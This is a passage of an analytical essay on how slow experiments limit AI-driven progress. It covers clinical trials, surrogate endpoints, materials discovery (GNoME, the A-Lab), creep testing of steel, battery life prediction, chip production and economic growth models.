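The RECOVERY trial counts against the idea that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Dexamethasone cut the risk of death by only about a sixth. With groups the size of RECOVERY's, it takes around 1,000 deaths to detect an effect that small. RECOVERY recorded nearly 1,600 because it had thousands of patients and about a quarter of them died within a month.

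A trial of this kind, called a platform, also uses patients more efficiently. Testing four drugs in separate trials takes eight groups of patients, while a platform needs five, because all four drugs share one control group. Researchers can also add drugs later without setting up a new trial. But if the control group does badly by chance, all four drugs will look better than they are.

RECOVERY's simple forms were acceptable partly because doctors already knew the side effects of the drugs it tested first. A trial of a new molecule needs blood tests and closer monitoring. For slow diseases, a platform would make trials cheaper and quicker to start, so more could be run, but a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks would still have to last until enough participants had heart attacks to show whether the drug worked.

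### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In vaccine trials, researchers normally wait for participants to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they vaccinate some of the volunteers, deliberately expose every volunteer to the disease and see who falls ill.

Suppose 60% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill and a vaccine prevents 80% of cases. The trial needs 12 cases by the formula for events. Reaching that number would take about 35 volunteers and a few weeks. If one person in a thousand normally gets the disease each year, it would take about 20,000 person-years of follow-up.

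Regulators have already accepted such evidence. In 2016 the FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora largely because of a study in which volunteers drank live cholera bacteria. The vaccine prevented 90% of moderate and severe cases ten days after vaccination and 80% after three months. In 2017 an Oxford challenge trial with 112 volunteers found that a typhoid vaccine prevented about 55% of infections. A field trial in 20,000 Nepali children later found that it gave 82% protection, so the challenge trial had correctly shown that the vaccine worked but had underestimated how well.

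Researchers usually restrict challenge trials to diseases they can treat, and to healthy young adults, who may respond differently from infants or the elderly. A few dozen volunteers are too few to reveal rare side effects, so a company still has to vaccinate thousands of people before approval. Researchers can't run challenge trials for cancer or dementia, because it would be unethical to cause either disease.

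### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Using surrogate endpoints could save more time than any other change discussed here, at least for slow diseases. An osteoporosis trial that measured bone density would need several hundred people for two years, while one that counts fractures needs at least 10,000 people for three to five years.

First, researchers had to show that density predicts fractures closely enough. A project that began in 2013 collected individual patient records from old trials. One analysis of 23 trials, with 91,779 participants, compared how much each drug raised hip density with how many fractures it prevented. A drug that raised density by about 1.4 percentage points more than placebo over two years almost certainly prevented spinal fractures. For hip fractures the threshold was about 3.2 points. The FDA accepted the measure at the end of 2025.

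Teslo, who studied the effort, says it took 12 years because the data were scattered among companies, few funders wanted to pay for a result that every competitor could use, and the FDA's procedure was long and unclear, not because scientific capability was lacking. An AI could have done the statistics in a day, but it couldn't have made the companies share their records. It might find other promising markers quickly, but somebody would still have to test them against trials that had run long enough to record what happened to patients.

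The shorter trials also give up safety data. A trial with a few hundred women would almost certainly have missed romosozumab's possible heart risk.

### When the marker improved and the patients didn't

A drug can affect patients in ways that a marker doesn't capture. If it cuts the risk of death by 20% through its effect on the marker but raises that risk by 25% through another effect, the overall risk is unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), even though the marker results look excellent.

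Bone density itself once misled researchers in this way. In a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35%. It didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and women on fluoride had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo. Fluoride made bone denser but weaker. The new measure uses the hip instead of the spine, and researchers tested it mostly on drugs that work in familiar ways. A drug with a new mechanism could again raise density without preventing fractures, and people hope AI will find such mechanisms.

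The best-known failure involves irregular heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Then a trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Torcetrapib, a later heart drug, raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%, but Pfizer stopped its development in 2006 after 93 patients on it had died in a 15,000-person trial, compared with 59 in the control group.

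Other drugs turned out not to work. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, mostly based on surrogates, and that had been on the market for more than five years. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in follow-up trials. Some of the others may work, but patients had taken them for years without anyone knowing whether they did.

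Trials that measure the right thing can also be too short. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 after trials that mostly lasted months. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it because a longer trial showed roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of use.

Delay also harms people, although nobody can name the patients who would have lived. Suppose a surrogate lets each drug for some disease reach patients three years sooner, 80% of the drugs work, and each working drug saves 1,000 lives a year. The average gain is 2,400 lives per drug. Each drug that doesn't work would have to kill 12,000 people before withdrawal to cancel that gain. A very widely used drug could do that if doctors took five years to notice the harm, as they did with Vioxx, but probably not if they noticed within months.

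So the case for surrogates depends partly on what happens after approval. HIV is the best precedent. The FDA approved HIV drugs based on measures such as the amount of virus in the blood, and longer experience confirmed that lowering this amount keeps patients alive. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirming trial be under way before it approves a drug early. AI that searches health records for unexpected harms could make early approval safer, if regulators act on what it finds.

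### Whether AI makes reform more likely

Teslo compares slow trials to London's housing shortage. Architects know how to build homes, but neighbours object to them, and better design software wouldn't change that. On this view, using AI to design better drugs wouldn't change regulators' incentives either. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a hearing in Congress, while one who delays a good drug is rarely criticised.

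Outside pressure sometimes changes how trials are regulated. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency created the early approval route that most of these cancer drugs used. That same year Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews got much faster. The 2026 reforms also came after outside pressure, this time from Chinese competition. BioCentury describes officials cooperating across agencies and party lines on a problem with no obvious political reward.

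AI could add to this pressure, depending on the kind of drug candidates it produces. A hundred more drugs against the same popular targets would mostly lengthen the FDA's queue, and a run of failures or injuries among them might make the agency stricter. If one drug visibly stopped Alzheimer's in an early trial, patients' families would quickly start campaigning for it in public. Amodei's hopes for reform seem most realistic in the second case, where the drug's large effect would also allow the remaining trials to be smaller.

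So far, governments have made the most progress on the easiest change, speeding up small early trials, which involve few patients and which companies can move to another country. Large Phase III trials are harder to move because each regulator wants evidence about its own patients, so governments face much less competitive pressure to speed them up. Surrogate endpoints for slow diseases depend on companies sharing data and on someone paying for the analysis. A government could legally require the sharing and fund the analysis, and neither step needs better AI.

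## Materials, chips and other things that must be made

A company can test a new alloy, battery or chip by heating samples, overloading them and running them day and night until they break. Unlike a clinical trial, this doesn't require finding volunteers or waiting for them to fall ill. But somebody has to make the samples first, then make the product in quantity, then show that it will last as long as customers need it to.

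### From a predicted crystal to a product

| Stage | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Software proposes a crystal and calculates whether it would hold together | Minutes to days |
| Synthesis | Chemists or robots make a little of it and check what they have | Days for an easy recipe, months or years for a hard one |
| Development | Researchers adjust the material until it does some job better than its rivals | 2 to 5 years |
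| Scale-up | Engineers build a pilot plant, then a factory | 3 to 6 years |
| Qualification | Tests show that the material is reliable enough for its intended use | Months for a power tool, up to 20 years for a reactor |

The stages of developing a new material overlap, and the time they take varies widely. In 2011 the US government's Materials Genome Initiative put the usual total, from initial research to first use, at 10 to 20 years. Lithium iron phosphate, now one of the main battery materials, took a little less time. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described it in 1997, and about nine years later A123 Systems was selling power-tool batteries made with it.

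Scale-up is slow partly because of geometry. A tank of the same shape as a beaker but ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much material and has only 100 times as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stayed cool enough in the beaker may overheat in the tank. Engineers find and fix such problems in a pilot plant before they build the factory.

AI has contributed most to the stages at the top of the table, where there is the least time to save. If prediction and synthesis take two years of a 15-year project, eliminating both would make the project 1.15 times as fast.

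### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that proposes new inorganic crystals, for instance by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimates each crystal's energy, physics calculations check the promising cases, and the network learns from the results. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of them stable in this theoretical sense, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025).

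The physics calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, but in a furnace the atoms may settle into a different arrangement or never react at all. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to estimate how many GNoME structures chemists could make, and the estimate was 347,833 out of 554,054, or 63%.

That share looks optimistic compared with the results of an actual attempt. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, scored unmade structures from GNoME and two other databases, used the scores to help pick 16 targets, and made seven. The sample is small, and more attempts might have made some of the other nine. But the experiments took only three days, so a laboratory could work through many such lists in a year.

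GNoME's crystals also differ from the ones chemists usually make. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that in a public sample of 5,000, only 3.6% used a combination of elements that appears in any crystal recorded experimentally since 1980. Google hasn't fully described how it chose the sample, so the rest of GNoME's crystals may be less unusual. Because the database of experimental crystals records only successes, we can't tell from it whether chemists never tried the unfamiliar combinations or tried them and got nothing worth recording.

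### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Berkeley, seemed to show that robots could keep up with the predictions. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays, while software identified the products and adjusted the recipes. In November 2023 its makers announced that it had produced 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

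Chemists objected within days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each product and concluded that none was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known materials in which the atoms are disordered.

Disorder matters because the prediction software usually considers only perfectly ordered crystals. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms sit at random in the same kinds of position. The software might list a version with the same atoms in a fixed pattern as a new material. If a laboratory then makes the ordinary random mixture, X-rays may not distinguish it from the predicted crystal, especially when the two elements scatter X-rays about equally. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in the small part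 of GNoME's database that they looked at.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. His team later reanalysed the data by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases and that the other four were inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the software's training data. They explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

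The A-Lab's makers no longer claim that its materials were new, and they and their critics still disagree about what some of the powders were. The correction went through peer review, which counts in its favour. If it's right, robots made roughly two materials a day with little help, which is a real gain in throughput. But the robots checked which crystal they had made, not whether it would improve a battery or a magnet, so their result doesn't show whether any of the powders is useful. Coley makes the related point that the molecules AI scores highest often underperform once chemists have made them.

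### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to have measured how AI affected materials research at an unnamed American firm with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with an AI tool had supposedly found 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*. Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely.

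In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" in a paper on AI and materials discovery, or in the paper's data. The paper therefore isn't evidence that AI speeds up materials discovery, though MIT's statement doesn't show that AI fails to do so.

### Ten years in an oven

A turbine or boiler pipe carries a load for decades while red-hot or nearly so. Under those conditions metal creeps, or slowly stretches, and eventually breaks. Designers need to know how much load the metal can bear for 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. Engineers don't want to wait that long, so they test the metal at a higher temperature, where its atoms move faster and it breaks sooner.

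To convert the hot test into a prediction they often use the Larson–Miller relation. For a given load, this quantity stays the same at every temperature:

T × (C + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours, and C is a constant, which TWI's *What is the Larson-Miller parameter?* gives as about 20 for common steels. Suppose a pipe in a power station has to last 100,000 hours at 873 kelvin (600°C). The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so the quantity is 873 × (20 + 5) = 21,825. At 973 kelvin it must have the same value, so C + log₁₀ t is 21,825 / 973 = 22.43. Subtracting 20 gives log₁₀ t = 2.43, so t is about 270 hours. A test of about 11 days at the higher temperature can therefore stand in for more than 11 years of service.

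A small error in C makes a large difference over such a distance. Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura (2025), in *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel*, measured it for a steel that power stations use widely, and got values from 18 to 21 for the plain metal and from 16 to 21 for welds. Suppose a sample breaks after 270 hours at 973 kelvin:

| Value of C | Predicted life at 873 kelvin |
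|---|---|
| 16 | 35,000 hours |
| 18 | 59,000 hours |
| 20 | 100,000 hours |
| 21 | 130,000 hours |

Engineers narrow this range by testing at several temperatures, and building codes add a safety margin. These measures don't help enough if the metal fails differently in service than it did in the tests.

### When the metal breaks for another reason

A hypothetical metal can fail in two ways, A and B. At 973 kelvin, A takes 270 hours and B takes 2,000, so every sample tested at that temperature breaks by A and researchers learn nothing about B. At 873 kelvin, A takes 100,000 hours but B takes only 30,000, because cooling slows B less than A. A pipe made of this metal and used at 873 kelvin would therefore break in under four years, even if researchers had predicted A perfectly.

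The high-strength steels that power stations adopted in the 1980s and 1990s had a similar problem. Pipes made of Grade 122 steel leaked at their welds after about 33,000 hours, and Grade 91 pipes after about 65,000. Yaguchi and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the steel being much weaker than the design codes assumed. Japanese experts have reviewed the assumed strengths about every five years since 2005 and have lowered them each time.

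Sawada (2026), in *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure*, explains what the short tests missed. Grade 91 gets its strength from a fine internal structure and from tiny particles that stop the metal's layers from sliding. The structure softens evenly under a heavy load, but under the lighter loads of real service it softens first along the old boundaries between grains, and over the years a harmful compound forms that uses up the fine particles. A test lasting a few weeks ends before much of this happens.

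*Errors of Creep Rupture Life Extrapolated by Time-Temperature Parameter Methods* (Maruyama, Baba and colleagues, 1994) found that how far engineers can safely extrapolate depends on whether the mechanism changes. If it stays the same, a prediction can reach more than ten times the length of the longest test without serious error. If it changes, even a prediction of less than three times that length can fail. Nobody knows in advance whether a new alloy will change its mechanism, so engineers usually limit extrapolation to a factor of three. A nuclear reactor with a design life of 60 years therefore needs up to 20 years of tests, according to *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel* (Kimura, 2024).

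Using more furnaces doesn't shorten a long creep test. Testing a thousand samples for one year shows only how the material behaves in its first year. This is why Japan's National Institute for Materials Science began a programme of long creep tests in 1966 and still runs it. One of its carbon steel samples broke after 232,983.5 hours, or more than 26 years.

Better analysis can help, though, and AI should be good at it. In 2003, a year before a steam leak led Japan to lower its limits, Kimura and two colleagues published a method that fits the high-load and low-load results separately instead of drawing one curve through both. It forecasts Grade 91's long-term strength much better and required no new kind of experiment. Yaguchi and colleagues saved time another way, by testing how much life was left in samples cut from pipes that had already spent about 117,000 hours in power stations. This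 only works for steels already in service.

*Mechanistic transition between inter- and trans-granular creep cracking* (2026) simulates the individual grains of a nickel alloy at 950°C and partly reproduces the change in behaviour at low loads that other researchers had already measured. Predicting such a change in an alloy that nobody has tested for long is harder, and researchers still disagree about established alloys. Some think that the effect of temperature on Grade 91 and similar alloys differs greatly between short and long tests. Yaguchi and colleagues found little sign of that in Grade 91, and they expect the argument to continue because so few data come from real operating conditions.

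Designers can use an alloy without waiting 20 years if they keep to lower loads or a shorter licensed life, and they can extend those limits as results arrive. The American code for reactors extended its strength values for Grade 91 from 300,000 hours to 500,000 hours in 2019, and the US nuclear regulator endorsed the new values in 2023.

### A battery's life from its first four days

To measure how long a battery cell lasts, testers normally charge and discharge it until it has lost a set share of its capacity, which can take months or years. *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) looked for the best way to charge a lithium iron phosphate cell in ten minutes. The team had 224 charging protocols to compare, each with a different pattern of currents. One cell took about 40 days to wear out, and their machine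 could hold 48 cells. Testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days.

They finished in 16 days by combining two methods. A statistical model used each cell's voltage and capacity over its first 100 cycles, about four days, to predict when the cell would wear out. Then an algorithm of the kind that runs self-driving laboratories used the predictions to choose the next 48 tests. Early prediction made each batch ten times shorter, and choosing the tests this way cut the number of batches from 14 to four, with 117 of the protocols never tried. Together, the two methods cut the testing time by a factor of 35.

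The 16 days don't include collecting the prediction model's training data or checking the result. The model was trained on 41 cells that had already been run to failure, and Attia and colleagues checked their answer by running another 45 to failure, five for each of nine protocols. Each set would fill one batch and take roughly 40 days. With both included, the search took about 96 days and the saving was closer to sixfold. Later searches on the same kind of cell could reuse the model.

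In the check, the predictions were somewhat biased, probably because the cells had spent different lengths of time in storage, but they put the nine protocols in nearly the right order. The best protocols used an almost steady current, while most battery researchers had recommended starting with a high current and tapering off.

That project dealt with one type of cell. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried the more useful task of predicting the life of new designs from old ones. They trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical cells, and tested it on 123 large flat ones with eight combinations of materials and design, from the battery maker Farasis. The system works in three steps:

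1. It picks the prototypes that would teach it most, and engineers build them and run them for 50 cycles.
2. It fits a physical model of a battery to the results. This gives 14 quantities, such as how fast the chemical reactions run, that mean the same thing in a small cell and a large one.
3. It predicts the life of those prototypes from the old data, then uses these predictions to estimate the life of designs that nobody has built.

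With data from 50 cycles of 51% of the prototypes, the average error was 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that testing all 123 cells in the usual way would take 1,333 days, against 33 with their method. Farasis paid for the study (University of Michigan Engineering, *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data*, 2026), and the researchers have not yet extended the method to safety or charging speed. Pregowska and Marynowicz later reported in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) that predictions start to become informative after only 5 to 20 cycles.

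A 40-fold saving on a test that everyone in the industry has to run is among the best results from using AI to speed up a slow experiment. It works because a battery's early behaviour shows signs of whatever will eventually wear it out, and because companies have already run thousands of cells until they wore out.

But the laboratory test may not reflect how batteries wear out in cars. Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* that cells last substantially longer under the stop-and-start currents of real driving than under the steady current of a standard test. Geslin told Technology Networks (*Real World Data Shows EV Batteries Outperform Lab Predictions*) that in a family car, which stands still most of the time, age wears the battery out more than use does. Testers can fit ten years of charging into a few months, but that doesn't reproduce ten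 years of ageing. They can warm the battery to age it faster, which brings back the problem that the power stations had with steel.

### How long a chip takes

Designing and making a chip involves several different kinds of waiting. The design times below come from Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), and the other times are typical for advanced chips.

| Step | Time | Do AI design tools shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
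| Design | 18 to 24 months | Yes, to under a year |
| First silicon (sample chips from the factory) | 3 to 5 months | No |
| Testing the samples | 2 to 4 months | Partly |
| Production run, including packaging | 4 to 6 months | No |
| New factory | 2 to 3 years to build, 1 to 2 more to reach full output | No |

Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Broadcom sent the design of their Jalapeño chip to the factory after about nine months. Chip design suits AI because software can check most of the work quickly. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) explains that the agents now sold by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens still depend on conventional tools. An agent can therefore propose a circuit, find out within hours that a signal arrives too late, and try again.

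The chip then has to be made in a factory, where a wafer goes through about a thousand steps as machines add, pattern and etch one layer after another. Factories can move an urgent batch to the front of each queue, which saves weeks but delays the others. Small customers share wafers to split the cost, and these runs have fixed dates. Ordering more than 200 chips can add one to three weeks, according to the 2026 guidelines from Europractice (2025), which organises such runs.

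If a chip takes 21 months to design, four to make as first samples (first silicon), three to test and five to put into production, the whole process takes 33 months. Cutting design to nine months would reduce the total to 21 months, making the process about 1.6 times as fast. Instant design would reduce it to 12 months, or 2.75 times as fast. AI could save more time by preventing mistakes. If the samples have a serious fault, the designers must correct it and wait for new ones, which adds about seven months on these figures.

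A finished chip design also needs factory capacity. In 2026 the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, were almost fully booked for the next two years, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Culpium expected the lead time to reach six quarters, or 18 months. That is longer than the 12 months that AI saves in design, so a company that designs a chip in nine months may have to book its wafers before it starts designing.

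### Capital, yield and reliability

TSMC is expanding about as fast as it can. It plans to start mass production of its newest chips at five facilities within a year, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls unprecedented. Each leading factory costs more than $20 billion, and the machines inside come from a few suppliers that have their own backlogs. Money can eventually remove this limit on throughput, unlike the limit set by the number of patients with a rare cancer. But a new factory still takes three to five years, about as long as a Phase III trial and its review.

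Factories can also get more from the wafers they already process, by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

A large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Halving the defects raises the yield to 67%, so the same factory makes about 50% more defect-free chips. Designers also include spare circuits, so a chip with one defect can often still be sold. To find the cause of a defect, engineers change the process and check whether the next wafers improve. If finished wafers take three months, engineers can run four rounds a year, one after another. They shorten some rounds by running only part of the process, and AI can help by reading the inspection images and choosing which change to try. But yield cannot exceed 100%, so a factory that starts at 45% can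 only slightly more than double its output this way.

Engineers have their biggest advantage over doctors in testing reliability, because they can speed up a product's aging in a way that nobody could with a patient. A common test runs chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Under the usual assumptions about how heat speeds up failure, this is equivalent to about nine years at 55°C. Engineers can also break as many samples as they can afford. They can sell a new material first for uses where failure is less serious, as A123 did with power tools, then use what they learn from customers to qualify it for cars.

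Engineers use accelerated tests much as clinical trials use surrogate endpoints, and the tests can mislead in the same way. Grade 91 steel did well in short tests but later weakened through a process those tests hadn't shown, much as fluoride made bones denser but more likely to break. AI will probably first speed up the development of products that have short lives and do little damage when they fail. A scooter battery could go through several generations while a reactor steel designed in 2026 is still in its first long test.

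## What slow experiments mean for the whole economy

A new drug or reactor steel can take more than ten years to test, but most of the economy doesn't depend on clinical trials or creep tests. Some research has no physical steps. Medicine could lag by a decade or more while other parts of the economy change quickly.

### Research that runs entirely on computers

In pure mathematics and parts of computer science, a computer can propose an answer, check it and use the result to choose the next attempt. DeBardeleben describes AI's progress in these fields. FunSearch, an early system, paired a language model that wrote programs with software that scored them. It made the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose in a many-dimensional grid without any three lying in a line. A later system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two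 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

By 2026 AI models were producing such results in large numbers. OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the 372 groups of results from a single model appeared in October. Each group took an average of about three hours of thinking, which is about an eighth of the time a human cell takes to divide once.

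DeBardeleben thinks the slow part is now reviewing and correcting the results and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics. Proof checkers such as Lean can do some of this work too.

AI research also happens mostly on computers, so it could speed up in the same way and then help every other field. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and they think it has been rising.

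AI could also speed up only some kinds of work. It might get better quickly at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but more slowly at practical work for which data are scarce. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to how fast research can go without physical steps, but we can infer little from it about how much of the economy will speed up too.

### Two ways to average fast and slow fields

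*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that drug trials are hard to speed up. Their main reply is that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. They argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none.

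Jones averages differently and describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. Very cheap software doesn't replace a hip operation or a house. As some goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever hasn't improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

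If half the economy advances ten times faster and the other half keeps its old pace, the ordinary average is 5.5. The harmonic mean, which Jones mostly uses for research tasks, is much lower:

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

| Share of the economy that advances ten times faster | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 8.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 9.1 times | 5.3 times |
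| 95% | 9.6 times | 6.9 times |

How long the gap between the sectors lasts determines which column is closer to the truth. Suppose both halves of the economy normally grow 2% a year, and AI raises growth in one half to 20%. At first the whole economy grows 11% a year, which is 5.5 times the old rate. Then the fast half's goods get cheaper and its share of spending shrinks. If the elasticity between the two halves is 0.5 (which corresponds to the harmonic mean), and workers and money can move freely, that share falls from 50% to 29% after ten years and 14% after 20. The whole economy's growth falls to 7.2% and then 4.6%. It reaches 1.8 times the old rate after about 26 years.

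So the ordinary average is accurate at first, but the harmonic mean is a better guide after a few decades. In this example, the first ten years produce about 45 years' worth of ordinary growth, which is far more than Jones's average implies but less than half of MacAskill and Moorhouse's century.

Jones notes that health works like the economy in this respect, because people depend on many organs and the failure of any one can kill them. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would add only about three years to the average life, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. Large gains in lifespan would require progress against most of the major diseases, including those with the slowest trials.

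MacAskill and Moorhouse make an allowance for slow experiments. They calculate that research effort has to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress, because ideas get harder to find and parallel teams duplicate work. They round this up to 1,000 and then multiply by ten to cover slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, so the 10,000-fold target looks easy to reach.

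That allowance assumes that more thinking can make up for missing experiments. In Jones's model, it can do so only up to a fixed limit, so ten million times as much thinking might achieve little more than a thousand times as much would. Eroom's law is a reason for caution, because drugs became far more expensive to develop even though, as OpenAI points out, DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold.

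MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to reuse old data, simulate more, design far better experiments and attract money for new laboratories, which robots would eventually run. All of that would help, but it wouldn't shorten the years a trial spends following its patients. Their forecast could still hold with slow trials if it is about technical capability in general, although the century's worth of progress would be uneven. Their list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, oral contraceptives, jet aircraft and nuclear power, all of which needed physical testing.

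### Growth without new science

The averaging matters less if economic growth doesn't depend much on research, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour of work grew about 1.9% a year. They attribute roughly a fifth of this growth, about 0.4 percentage points, to public and private research. About half came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

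On those figures, if AI multiplied the contribution of research by ten and changed nothing else, growth would roughly triple, from 1.9% to 5.5% a year. That would be a huge increase, but far less than tenfold. Erdil and Barnett expect automating ordinary jobs to add more to growth, because the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

Erdil and Barnett also think research will be among the harder jobs to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do can be done with abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The most important was handling toxic materials safely. An AI that could do all 14 could also do many other jobs, so they expect large-scale automation of ordinary work to come before any scientific boom. Their argument fits well with slow experiments and hardly depends on whether clinical trials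 are slow.

The weak point is the estimate of one fifth, which probably gives research too little credit. Some of the equipment that made workers more productive existed only because researchers had invented it, so growth can't be divided neatly between research and equipment. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research explained all the growth that extra equipment and labour don't explain, 1% more research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

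In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, goes further and assumes no new science. He starts from an AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost. He argues that it could also operate robots, because machines can already do skilled physical work when a skilled person controls them remotely. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

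Binder then uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the amounts of electricity, ore and machinery that aluminium smelters need. Today it's pointless to build factories much faster than the workforce grows, because nobody could staff them. If factories can also make robots to do that work, the economy can put most of its output into more factories and robots. He calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

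Slow trials don't affect this result, because the tables describe American industry in 2017, and every alloy, chip and chemical in them had already passed its tests. Binder also argues that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Chip factories may limit growth even more. A new one takes three to five years to reach full output, so an economy that doubled every two years would have to order them about two doublings before it needed them.

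Robot production is also far below what he describes. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output is doubling about every three years on average across all types of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times present production. Going from there to 20 million a year would take more than five doublings, or about five years if output doubles every year and 16 if it doubles every three. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, and many of Binder's robots would be arms, cranes and excavators rather than humanoids.

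Binder's argument depends most on the claim that an AI good at remote work will soon be good at physical work. If robots need years of practice on real building sites before anyone trusts them, slow physical testing would delay the industrial boom too. He wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to doing every remote job.

### How long adoption takes

Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. This took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because engineers had to show that each improvement worked on slightly harder roads before they could risk the next.

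Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

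Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new knowledge about people, from the effects of a drug to those of an economic policy, often requires experiments on people, and they think society won't and shouldn't let these multiply quickly. Slow trials strengthen their case that AI will affect the economy slowly, however fast its methods improve. But their case doesn't depend on slow trials, because hospitals and factories would still have to reorganise even if trials became fast.

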